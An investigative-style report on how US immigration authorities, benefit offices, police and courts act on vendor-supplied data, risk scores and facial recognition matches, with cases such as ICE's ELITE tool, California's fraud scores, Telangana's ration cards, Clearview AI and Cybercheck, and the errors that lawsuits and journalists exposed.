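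Both points have some force. Governments are not obliged to give foreigners visas, and American courts rarely review a consul's refusal. A consular officer may have only a few minutes with an applicant, and posts can show that the applicant lied about a simple fact. If a tourist's page advertises her services as a wedding photographer in Miami next month, an officer can reasonably ask whether she plans to work there. The March 2025 cable describes this sort of use. Clayton and Jude quote its statements that posts "may open lines of inquiry" about an applicant's credibility and purpose of travel, and that officers may revoke a visa only if they have particular information showing that the holder is ineligible under a specific provision of the law.

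The argument that a visa is a privilege is much weaker for people already in the United States, since Judge Young held that the First Amendment protects them. The government's own rules weaken the argument that the posts are public. If an applicant made her account public because a consulate told her to, her posts are public only because the state required it. Nissenbaum's test also weighs against this argument, because a joke written for forty friends reaches a new recipient on new terms when a visa officer reads it.

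USCIS reported 12,502 social media checks in fiscal year 2025, but that count does not measure how well the checks work. It does not include how many uncovered a threat that other screening had missed, or how many led to a mistaken refusal. The Inspector General had found a similar kind of measure inadequate eight years earlier.

### The unions' lawsuit

Three unions with many noncitizen members, including the United Automobile Workers (UAW), which represents large numbers of graduate students, sued on free-speech grounds in a federal court in New York in October 2025. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), they accuse DHS and the State Department of jointly running a programme that searches noncitizens' posts for opinions the government dislikes and threatens the people who hold them. These opinions include criticism of American institutions and comments on Kirk's murder. Femia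 (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, writes for the unions' side that the programme forces noncitizens to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status.

The unions surveyed their members about whether they had changed what they did online:

| Union | Members who knew of the programme | Of these, changed their social media activity | Noncitizen respondents | Of these, changed their activity |
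|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Automobile Workers | 770 | 61.2% | 257 | 84.4% |
| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 32.5% | 9 | 44.4% |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 32.9% | 54 | 79.6% |

In all, 264 of the 320 noncitizens had changed their behaviour. The most common changes concerned criticism of the Trump administration and of Israel. Some members had also stopped going to rallies or turned down union posts. The figures are weak evidence of how common self-censorship is, because frightened members were more likely to answer and the unions asked the questions for a lawsuit. They are better evidence that it exists, and that it also affects citizens with noncitizen relatives, students or colleagues.

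The government answered mainly that the unions had no right to sue. Clayton and Jude argued that the surveys were aggregates, that the individual members were anonymous and faced no imminent threat, and that immigration law sends challenges to deportation through the immigration courts. They also said there was no single programme, only different agencies with different tools and purposes. They said the Associated Press was wrong to report that the State Department would review the social media of everyone with a US visa, some 55 million people. They noted that the unions had named nobody who lost an immigration benefit because of USCIS's vetting. That is a fair criticism, but applicants can hardly identify such cases if nobody tells them what part their posts played in the decision.

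On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, he found that the unions could sue on behalf of their members and for harm to the unions themselves, and he ordered the government to file an answer that month. He has not decided whether the surveillance is lawful, and the government can still dispute the unions' account of it.

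### ICE monitors its critics

ICE now uses similar methods on people who talk about ICE, whatever their citizenship. The Office of Professional Responsibility, one of the units that used Giant Oak's rankings, is involved again.

In a statement of objectives for a monitoring contract, ICE wrote that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years. It said that much of this began online and had since spread to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. Threats of violence are crimes, but the work ICE described to contractors went well beyond finding them. The Intercept found that ICE also wanted analysis of sentiment, a list of possible relatives and associates, and software that could search the internet from a photograph of someone's face. Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down* mentions flags for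 a "proclivity for violence". ICE set a one-hour deadline in high-priority cases for a related team of contractors who would trace people for arrest.

On 1 December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*, based on public documents. ICE planned to follow posts "in real-time" on many platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and sought contractors to send daily reports on "negative references to ICE". An August 2025 privacy assessment had cleared the monitoring. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that contractors may look for deleted posts, work out where users are and compile psychological profiles. They must mark posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative, and file reports even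 when they have nothing to report.

Marking a post's tone is a poor way to find threats. "ICE should leave my city" is negative and harmless, while "Looking forward to visiting you and the kids at home" sounds friendly but could terrify an agent. A contractor who must file reports every day will find far more harmless criticism than threats, so ICE ends up with a record of who dislikes it. Jeramie Scott of EPIC told the *Monitor* that the agency appears to be using threats as an excuse to go after people whose views it dislikes. The documents show that contractors were supposed to collect criticism, but not how often ICE acts on it.

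In one known case, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos in New York, at a polling site where she was working in June 2026. They handed her a written warning over a post naming Jonathan Ross, the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post and sign the warning. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which would be much more serious. She denies it, has reportedly not been charged, and has filed a public records request for the evidence.

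ICE has also tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* summarises an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that ICE had paid contractors millions to identify accounts it considered threatening and had subpoenaed social media companies for the users' identities. Reddit objected that its users were exercising their right to free speech. The government also used grand jury subpoenas, but brought no charges in those cases.

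ICE will not directly notify the people whose posts it collects. According to its privacy assessment, they can avoid monitoring by posting nothing or by restricting who can see their posts. A foreign student who needs a new visa cannot safely do either, because the State Department requires a public profile and its officers may treat an empty one as a reason for doubt.

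## How do purchased records and scores guide immigration arrests and detention?

ICE buys newer addresses to find people it wants to arrest, because its own files may hold only the ones they gave years ago. It also pays companies to check addresses in person and to predict which people will stop reporting to it.

### From a name to an address

ICE has long used two commercial tools to look people up by name, LexisNexis's Accurint and Thomson Reuters's CLEAR. LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE* (2026) covers both companies, which are best known for selling legal research. The Intercept (2021) reported that LexisNexis's February 2021 contract covered credit histories, bankruptcy records, licence plate images and mobile phone subscriber details. People who move house usually tell their bank and phone company, so these records are better than an old immigration file for finding them.

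ICE staff ran more than a million Accurint searches in seven months of 2021, according to The Intercept (2022). One critic told the site that nothing in the records suggested ICE was using the tool only for serious crime.

CLEAR's future at ICE is less certain. In July 2026, 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’* revealed ICE's plan to buy access to Thomson Reuters's databases, which include Social Security numbers, ethnicity, social media posts and locations. After public criticism, ICE dropped the exclusive deal and opened the contract to other bidders, though Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* notes that Thomson Reuters could still win it.

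### One decision, many suppliers

A list of tools that 404 Media obtained and published in July 2026 shows how many other suppliers can contribute to a single search. The 12-page list dates from May 2024 and includes 115 government and commercial systems, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*.

An investigator who has only a phone number can find a name and an address through Accurint or Whooster, a service that matches billions of phone and public records. ISO ClaimSearch, an insurance industry database, may then identify the person's car. LEARN, a network of licence plate readers, can show where the car has been, and Locate X, the phone-tracking tool, can show which devices were at the address. ClaimSearch holds more than 1.8 billion insurance claims and 58 million medical bills, and 404 Media's *ICE Is Searching a Massive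 Insurance and Medical Bill Database* found that agents were using it to find people to deport. Reporting a minor car crash to an insurer may therefore give ICE a person's current address.

Each step depends on a match made by a different company. If each of four matches is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time. An officer sent to the wrong person's home would have to go back through four suppliers to find the mistake.

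The list does not show how often staff used each tool or how they checked the results before acting. Some systems required special approval. DHS told 404 Media that ICE, like other law enforcement agencies, uses technology to investigate crime and support its operations.

### Palantir's map

The leaked list is too old to include ELITE, a tool made by the software company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the tool maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that every deportation officer's phone comes with it. New recruits could use it before ICE had finished checking their backgrounds, and the government never published the legally required privacy assessment. Neither DHS nor Palantir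 answered Loftus's questions. Palantir has also been building ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to pursue and tracking each case through enforcement.

Much of the data known to reach these tools comes from government. ELITE's score uses addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. ICE also gave Palantir data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to court proceedings recounted in Techdirt's *ICE Illegally Scooped Up Medicaid Data, Then Shared It With Palantir* (2026). ICE shared voter data with Palantir as well, and the company was preparing to load it into a tool built for ICE, according to internal documents described in Knutson's *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (2026).

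ICE also plans to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data that it can feed into a Palantir platform, according to procurement records covered in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). In these cases, the state supplies records to a company's software and gets a ranked address back.

### What a confidence score of 90 means

If ELITE's address scores work as probabilities, about 90 of every 100 people whose listed address scores 90 live at that address. ICE has published no test of this. Without one, an officer can tell only that the software ranks an address scoring 90 above one scoring 70.

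The score may also count the same evidence twice. If the software raises the score when sources agree, it would do so even if a broker had copied a wrong address from a government file.

Even when testing supports a score of 90, the score only estimates whether someone lives at an address, and an officer outside needs to know whether the person leaving is the target. Suppose that, if the record is right, four adults live there, one of them is the target, and each is equally likely to leave first in the morning. The chance that the first adult out is the target is then 0.9 × 0.25, or about 22 percent. The score also can't show that the target is home at a particular time, so, as Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* argues, it is poor support for a judge's warrant to enter a home. Without such a warrant, agents making civil immigration arrests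 generally wait in the street or another public place.

Weak scores become more useful to ICE when it looks at a whole building. If ELITE's map shows 20 targets in a building of 200 residents, and each target has a 30 percent chance of living there, ICE should expect to find six of them. If the chances are independent, it would almost certainly find at least one. The map doesn't show which six, and the other 194 residents would have to walk past the same officers. According to 404 Media, an ICE officer testified that he would choose a dense cluster over a single pin with about a 10 percent chance of being right.

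### The arrests in Woodburn, Oregon

That testimony came from a lawsuit over an October 2025 operation in Woodburn, a farming town in Oregon, and is the best public account of how officers use ELITE. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, officers said the app marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities and could include naturalised citizens. Testimony also described the app's leads as generally "not accurate".

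Officers went to an apartment complex because of what their field office called intelligence, and one officer described the complex as "target rich". They saw a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate, and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The registered owner may not be the driver, because people lend vans and share lifts to work.

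During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman known in court as M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. One search returned a "similar person" and another returned someone else. The officer testified that he "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The team took her to a detention centre in Washington state and recorded that she had entered the country unlawfully. She had come on a valid visa, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*. ICE released her the next day without explanation and left her to find her own way home.

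In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled that ICE had probably broken the law by making immigration arrests without warrants. Officers may do this only if they judge that the person is likely to escape before they can get a warrant, and these officers had not properly made that judgement. The government replied that a January memo now required agents to make and record the judgement every time, but Kasubhai doubted that agents were following the memo. The government appealed in April, and in June Kasubhai certified the case as a class action, according to the docket in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (2025).

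DHS has defended Mobile Fortify by saying that it doesn't scrape social media or rely on publicly available data. That addresses concerns about the source of the photographs, but M-J-M-A-'s problem was that the app could not identify her. Quotas probably mattered as much as the software. An agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Such a target gives a team a reason to act on leads it knows are weak.

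In January 2026, ICE agents in St Paul, Minnesota, forced their way into the home of ChongLy Thao, a US citizen, and led him outside in his underwear in freezing weather, the Associated Press reported. DHS said the agents were looking for two convicted sex offenders who lived there, but Thao's family said neither man did. DHS did not say which record had supplied the address, so the raid can't be counted as a failure of ELITE or of any broker.

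### Paying companies to find people

ICE also pays private firms for skip tracing, a debt collectors' term for finding people who have moved without leaving an address. In October 2025 it asked companies how they would handle lists of 10,000 people. By late November the plan had grown to monthly batches of up to 50,000 cases for each contractor. WIRED's *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms* put the full docket at 1.5 million people. Ten firms each handling 50,000 cases a month would get through it in three months.

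ICE sends a contractor a file of case details, such as names, dates of birth and last known addresses. The contractor searches public records, commercial databases and the web, then sends someone to confirm and photograph the address. ICE's October request told firms to look for a home first, and for a workplace only if they couldn't find a home. In August 2026 ICE placed $57.1 million of new orders with 14 companies, each about three times the size of the first orders, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*.

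Some of the work is automated. ICE has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. The company says its AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, can track people and map their families and associates. An early mistake would be serious because later steps depend on it. If an agent starts with the wrong Maria Lopez, it will map the wrong woman's family, and the map will look as complete as a correct one.

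Contractors earn a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy. How well the accuracy bonus guards against errors depends on how ICE finds out that an address is wrong. A photograph of a house doesn't prove that the person lives there. Speed is much easier to measure, and firms earn a bonus for verifying a location within one or two weeks, according to an American Immigration Council analysis summarised in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets*. An investigator who is 80 percent sure of an address on day six could check again the following week, but the firm might then lose its speed bonus. The council found no public information on how contractors vet their data or correct errors.

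ICE officials also told contractors that they wanted cases completed "as quickly as possible", according to a *Washington Post* report cited by The Marshall Project (2026). One contractor, Fraud Inc., operates from an apartment in Conroe, Texas, and could earn more than $25 million. Its president told Scripps News that he aimed to find as many undocumented immigrants as possible to take advantage of the bonuses. On its website, the firm promises to "validate our clients' suspicions", although ICE hired it to check whether addresses are correct. None of the ten original contractors commented for The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025).

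### The Hurricane Score

Another of the ten is BI Incorporated, which also runs ICE's electronic monitoring of people it has released while their cases continue. BI computes the "Hurricane Score", an estimate of how likely someone in the programme is to abscond, meaning to stop reporting and disappear.

According to DHS's public inventory of AI uses, the score comes from a machine learning model trained on past cases, which rates each participant's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The model uses the programme's own records, such as how long the person has been enrolled and whether she has broken its rules. An officer sees the score when deciding how closely to supervise her, for instance whether a phone app is enough or she should wear an ankle monitor. DHS says the officer makes the decision and weighs other information too.

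A score of 5 means that a person's record resembles those of people who absconded. It doesn't give the person's odds of absconding, which could be low even in the top group if few participants abscond. The score could also reinforce itself. If a flat ankle monitor battery counts as a violation, stricter supervision will produce more violations, which will seem to justify the high score that led to the supervision.

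BI's owner, the private prison company GEO Group, has a financial interest in the outcome. Bloomberg's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group's Surveillance Work* (2026) reported that GEO was ICE's largest contractor in 2025, with more than $800 million in business. Its tracing contract is worth up to $121 million over two years. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) found that ICE's move from the cheap phone app to ankle monitors was bringing GEO significant revenue. GEO can therefore earn money from finding, monitoring and detaining the same person. There is no public evidence that BI has skewed the score, but outsiders cannot test it.

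Policy can also make the score irrelevant, so that someone who scores 1 can get the same device as someone who scores 5. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that ICE had told staff to put ankle monitors on everyone in the programme whenever possible.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

ICE already had similar software of its own, the Risk Classification Assessment, which has been in national use since 2013 and helps officers decide whether to detain a person after arrest. An officer enters facts such as criminal record, family ties and medical needs, and the software applies ICE's own rules to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of flight. It then recommends what to do, and a supervisor can overrule it. Unlike the Hurricane Score, the software belongs to ICE, so the agency can't blame a supplier for the results. Researchers have obtained records of how it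 works through freedom-of-information requests.

Those records show that ICE repeatedly adjusted the software in ways that favoured detention, as Kate Evans and Robert Koulish document in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). DHS's Inspector General concluded in 2015 that the tool took too much time and did not work well for deciding whom to release. Reuters later reported that in 2017 ICE removed release from the recommendations the tool could make. The agency said that officers could still overrule it.

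Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York field office released about 47 percent of the people the tool rated low risk, according to ICE data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union. Over roughly the next two years, it released about 3 percent. In 2020 Judge Hellerstein ordered the office to go back to deciding each case individually.

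## What happened when benefit offices, police and courts acted on vendors' scores?

Benefit offices, police forces and criminal courts also buy finished scores and matches. Their decisions are usually easier to contest than an arrest by ICE, because a claimant can appeal and a defendant can challenge the evidence at trial. Those challenges, along with some good reporting, show how well the vendors' conclusions withstood scrutiny.

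### California's fraud scores

In spring 2020 the US government extended unemployment benefit to self-employed people and let them claim for earlier weeks. California's unemployment office, the Employment Development Department (EDD), normally checks a claim against an employer's payroll, which self-employed people don't have. Fraudsters with stolen identities could collect several thousand dollars in a first payment. *The 2022-23 Budget*, a February 2022 briefing from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, gives state officials' later estimate that fraud in the federal programme may have reached $18.7 billion.

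By the autumn, EDD had stopped backdating claims and begun checking new applicants through ID.me, a company whose software compares a person's selfie with their identity documents. In December, EDD hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to score the nearly 10 million claims that predated the new check for fraud, using what the analysts call "potentially fraudulent characteristics". EDD then stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning anyone. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me before payments would resume.

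At least 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, so at least 55 percent were false positives. The true share may be higher, because people who don't reply aren't necessarily committing fraud. In February 2021, Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reported EDD's interim count. About 409,000 people had verified their identities, 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed. EDD knew of or suspected fraud in 67,000 cases. EDD's figures don't show whether the score caught tens of thousands of fraudulent claims or several hundred thousand.

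Even by the lowest count, about one in 16 of the claims the software flagged was fraudulent, a better rate than EDD's own staff achieved. A team appointed by the governor had found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they picked out for closer review. The comparison somewhat favours the software, which was searching claims from the months when fraud was heaviest. But most of the harm came from EDD's decision to stop payments before checking the claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that legitimate claimants missed weeks of payments. EDD could have kept paying while it asked for proof, though real fraudsters would then have received a few more weeks' benefits. Some years earlier, Michigan's MiDAS system had shown how badly automated fraud findings could go wrong.

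In 2022 the governor proposed to keep using the Thomson Reuters software. The Legislative Analyst advised the legislature to reject the contracts because most of the fraud had been in federal programmes that had ended, and the software had hurt several hundred thousand people with valid claims. The analysts also had doubts about ID.me, which suspended claimants had to use to restore their benefits. ID.me's chief executive had just admitted that the company compared people's faces with large databases without telling its clients.

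### A rickshaw puller's car in Telangana

Samagra Vedika began as a police system for identifying criminals in Telangana, a state in southern India. The state government later used it to decide who qualified for subsidised food. It uses matching software from a private firm, Posidex Technologies, to combine records from many sources into a profile of a household's assets. A family that appears to own a car can lose its ration card.

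Bismillah Bee's family lost its card this way. Her late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. According to the Pulitzer Center, which helped fund the investigation that exposed the system, the software had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and officials accepted the match.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when offices spell the same name differently. If the software requires identical names, a car owner whose licence says "Sayed H. Ali" keeps his subsidised rice because another record spells his name differently. If it accepts near matches, it will sometimes record one man's car as another's. Somebody has to choose how close a match must be. Missing a car owner costs the state a small subsidy, while a false match takes away a poor family's food, and the family has no say in the choice.

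Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government at first said that everyone affected was fraudulent and that removing them had saved large sums. An investigation found that several thousand of the exclusions were wrongful. Nobody has shown that most were, and some may not have involved the software, since the central government directive behind the disputed cancellations dates from 2016.

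In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in person. It also wanted to know how officials had applied the 17 criteria behind the cancellations, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. Bee and at least four other women went to the state's High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were entitled to food. Those two still had to wait until the state issued new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Posidex didn't answer the reporters' questions. Amnesty International (2024) examined the matching technology and raised concerns about the rights to social security and privacy. Its *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) called for governments to give up any system whose serious risks they can't reduce. Telangana kept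 the technology and used it to decide who would get the new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

### Equifax and proof of work

American benefit offices also buy payroll records, rather than scores, from the credit bureau Equifax. Employers send the records to its database, The Work Number, at the end of each pay period. A caseworker enters an applicant's details and gets back the applicant's employer, wages and often hours. Equifax (2025) said the database covered more than 4.4 million employers. *Got Your (Work) Number* (Hartly, 2025), a survey of state plans for the National Health Law Program, found that 39 states used the database when renewing people's Medicaid coverage.

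Officials can also draw wrong inferences from payroll data, which looks more factual than a score, for example when the record reflects somebody else's work. In 2014 California charged a woman with benefit fraud because The Work Number showed her earning wages at a restaurant where she had never worked. Vanessa Muniz Gerena, a homemaker in Virginia, lost her food assistance after identity thieves took jobs in her name. Her report showed her holding jobs in Alabama and Florida at the same time, more than 600 miles apart. She sued under the federal credit reporting law in 2024, in *Muniz Gerena v. Equifax Workforce Solutions, LLC*.

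Missing records can also mislead officials, and this will matter more from January 2027, when a 2025 law often called H.R. 1 will require most states to make Medicaid for many low-income adults depend on 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or a combination. Somebody who works but isn't in Equifax's database, The Work Number, looks the same as somebody who isn't working. Workers can be missing because employers join voluntarily and gig workers usually aren't on anyone's payroll. To address that gap, Equifax offers a product that adds other kinds of income.

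Under the federal rules, summarised in CMS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a state must first try to verify work or an exemption from data it can already get. If that fails, it must send the person a notice and allow 30 days to reply before it refuses or ends coverage. Until 2028, the state may accept a signed declaration. From 2028, it must ask for documents whenever a person can reasonably get them.

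Hartly worries about delay because payroll data can run two to four weeks behind. The rule makes this less of a problem for people already enrolled, since a state may ask for as little as one qualifying month in a six-month period. A monthly income of $580 counts as proof, which a cashier on $15 an hour earns in 39 hours. Delay matters more for new applicants because the state looks only at the one to three months just before they apply. If someone starts work in March and applies in early April, their pay may not show up in the data in time.

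Automatic checks help people when the data is right, because anyone the database clears has no forms to fill in, and Hartly supports them for that reason. When Arkansas tried work requirements in 2018, some 18,000 people lost coverage in under a year, mostly because of paperwork rather than failure to work.

#### Nebraska goes first

Nebraska began enforcing the Medicaid work rule on 1 May 2026, eight months early. According to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*, the state expected to clear about 72 percent of some 70,000 people by checking databases, including data held by credit rating agencies. The other nearly 20,000 must submit proof themselves when their renewals come up over the year. Many of them probably qualify. Diana and Mudumala (2026), in *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, estimated that about 65 percent of the adults without dependent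 children who could face the rule already work 80 hours a month or attend school. State officials said they didn't plan to hire more staff.

By the end of August the state had removed 533 people and turned down 557 applications under the rule, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. The numbers are small so far, and some of these people may not have met the requirement. The state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that he regards appeals as the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the process works. Appeals can signal a problem, but they are a poor measure of how many errors occur, because people who never open a notice won't appeal. In California, more people had left EDD's email unopened by February 2021 than had verified their identities.

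#### What the vendors sell and what they risk

In January 2026 the federal government announced agreements with more than 15 companies, including Equifax and its rivals Experian and TransUnion, to help states apply the Medicaid work requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech, Financial Firms Sign On to Build Medicaid Work Requirement* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape* reports that some vendors offer to run the eligibility rules inside their own products and tell the state whether a person complies. A state that accepts this buys the vendor's conclusion instead of wage records, and a caseworker who wants to explain a refusal may need the vendor's help. The federal rule still requires states to keep the information behind each decision and be able to produce it.

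It's less clear what a mistake costs the vendor. Warren and Wyden (2026), with Senator Bernie Sanders, asked Equifax whether any of its contracts penalise it when wrong data causes someone to lose benefits. They pointed out that the federal consumer finance regulator had fined the company $15 million in 2025 for failing to properly investigate errors in its credit reports. Equifax's prices have been rising, and South Dakota's costs more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025.

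### A threat colour for every address

Police in Fresno, California, tried a program called Beware, made by the emergency communications company Intrado. When someone called 911, Beware searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media for the address and the people linked to it. It gave officers a green, yellow or red threat rating before they arrived. Intrado treated the formula as a trade secret, so the police couldn't explain a rating.

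The *Washington Post* reported in January 2016 that city councilman Clinton Olivier had asked the police chief to look him up at a public hearing. Olivier was rated green, but his house was rated yellow, possibly because of a previous occupant. He pointed out that officers would treat whoever opened the door as if they were rated yellow. The newspaper also mentioned a woman whose rating had reportedly gone up because she had posted about a card game called Rage.

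The police also had a success. Officers answering a call about a man who was threatening his ex-girlfriend saw a red rating, held back and brought in a negotiator. The man, who had a gun, surrendered. But he had a firearms conviction, which police could have found in their own files. The case shows that it helps to check a person's record before knocking, but it is little evidence that the colour rating itself is useful. After the hearing, the chief said he would ask Intrado to turn off the colour ratings.

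### Marketing categories in a Durham custody suite

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, built its own model with researchers at the University of Cambridge and bought only one component. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) predicted whether people in custody would commit a serious new offence (high risk), a lesser one (moderate risk) or none (low risk) over the next two years. It combined the votes of 509 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions learned from about 104,000 past custody records. Custody officers used the result to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme meant for the moderate-risk group that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to a set of conditions.

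Most of HART's 34 inputs described a suspect's criminal history. One came from Mosaic, a product that Experian sells to marketers. Mosaic sorts British households into types with names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage", using data about the people who live in each area. HART used the type as information about the individual suspect, who may have had little in common with his neighbours.

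The campaign group Big Brother Watch drew attention to Mosaic's role in 2018. Academics who had worked with the force also warned that using postcodes could create a feedback loop, since more policing in an area produces more arrests there, which makes its residents look riskier. They wrote that Durham planned to drop one of the model's two postcode measures. No case has come to light in which Mosaic alone kept somebody off Checkpoint, and one would be hard to find because the model combines the votes of 509 trees. The force later stopped using HART. Because police and academics had built the model themselves, outsiders could at least read its list of inputs, which nobody in Fresno could do.

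### Clearview AI's matches

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Its software converts each face into a string of numbers, as it does with any picture a police officer uploads. It then shows the officer the photographs with the closest numbers and links to the pages they came from. The company promotes the size of its collection, but a larger collection also makes lookalikes more likely. In 2023 it claimed to have 30 billion images. If the software wrongly matched only one in every hundred million pairs of strangers, a search of that many images would still return about 300 photographs of the wrong people.

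In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on suspicion of stealing designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The *New York Times* reported that a detective in Jefferson Parish had relied on a Clearview facial recognition match. The warrant application cited only a "credible source", so the judge who signed the warrant had no reason to ask about the software. Reid spent six days in jail. The case collapsed after his lawyers supplied pictures of him, in which police noticed a mole that the thief didn't have.

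Police usually say that a match is only a lead and that they look for other evidence. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* found that 15 American police departments had arrested people after face matches without any independent evidence. The checks police make may also be weaker than they look. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a different system matched his old driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Before the arrest, they showed his picture in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so the contractor was very likely to pick him too.

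Clearview has also identified people who were guilty. Indiana police told the *New York Times* that they used it to identify a gunman from a bystander's video within 20 minutes. He had no driving licence and no adult arrest, so he would not have turned up in government databases. In Florida, a defence lawyer used Clearview to find a witness who cleared his client of causing a fatal crash. Police and prosecutors could give defendants the same access, but few do.

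In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview, because a public body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The force disagreed that it had to check whether Clearview had gathered its information lawfully, but accepted his recommendations. By then Clearview had already left Canada.

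### Cybercheck in court

Cybercheck, sold by a small Canadian company called Global Intelligence, produced reports for police that placed suspects at crime scenes. The company said its algorithms searched public online sources for a person's "cyber profile" and found where that person's devices had connected to nearby wireless equipment. A report gave a place, a time and an accuracy figure, often above 90 percent. The company said police had used Cybercheck in thousands of cases across some 40 US states.

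Forensic experts doubted that Cybercheck could work as described, because wireless routers don't generally publish a history of the phones that have passed them. In Akron, Ohio, the defence lawyer Donald Malarcik asked for the software and its methods on behalf of clients charged with murder. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, wouldn't disclose them, and he said that Cybercheck didn't keep the data behind its reports, which meant nobody could rerun a search. In one case, according to the defence, the first report placed the suspect at the scene more than two weeks after the shooting. A second report gave the right date and was otherwise much the same. A defence motion also accused Mosher of lying under oath about his experience as an expert witness.

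An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck report because Mosher wouldn't reveal the method. A New York judge kept another out of a murder trial because prosecutors hadn't shown that the technique was reliable. NBC News and *WIRED* reported in 2024 that prosecutors in Akron had withdrawn Cybercheck evidence from cases in which the defence had challenged it. But a jury in the same county had already convicted a defendant in an earlier murder trial after hearing Cybercheck evidence. Judges don't always require vendors to disclose how their products work, as Wisconsin's ruling on the COMPAS risk score shows.

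### What exposed the errors, and who paid

| System | What exposed the problem | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| California fraud scores | Claimants proved their identity, and the state counted them | Claimants, who missed weeks of payments |
| Samagra Vedika | Journalists, and families who went to court | Families without rations |
| The Work Number | People who found false jobs on their records | Claimants, one of whom sued Equifax |
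| Beware | A councilman who asked for his own rating | No known victim |
| HART | Academics and campaigners who read the list of inputs | No known victim |
| Clearview AI | Reid's lawyers, with photographs | Reid, in jail time and legal fees |
| Detroit's face match | Williams, who didn't look enough like the thief | Williams, then the city |
| Cybercheck | Defence lawyers who asked for the method | Defendants facing murder charges |

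These errors came to light when people could check a result against facts they knew or had the power to demand an explanation, not through vendors' announcements. Journalists who obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model could also run it themselves, which no outsider could do with Beware or Cybercheck.

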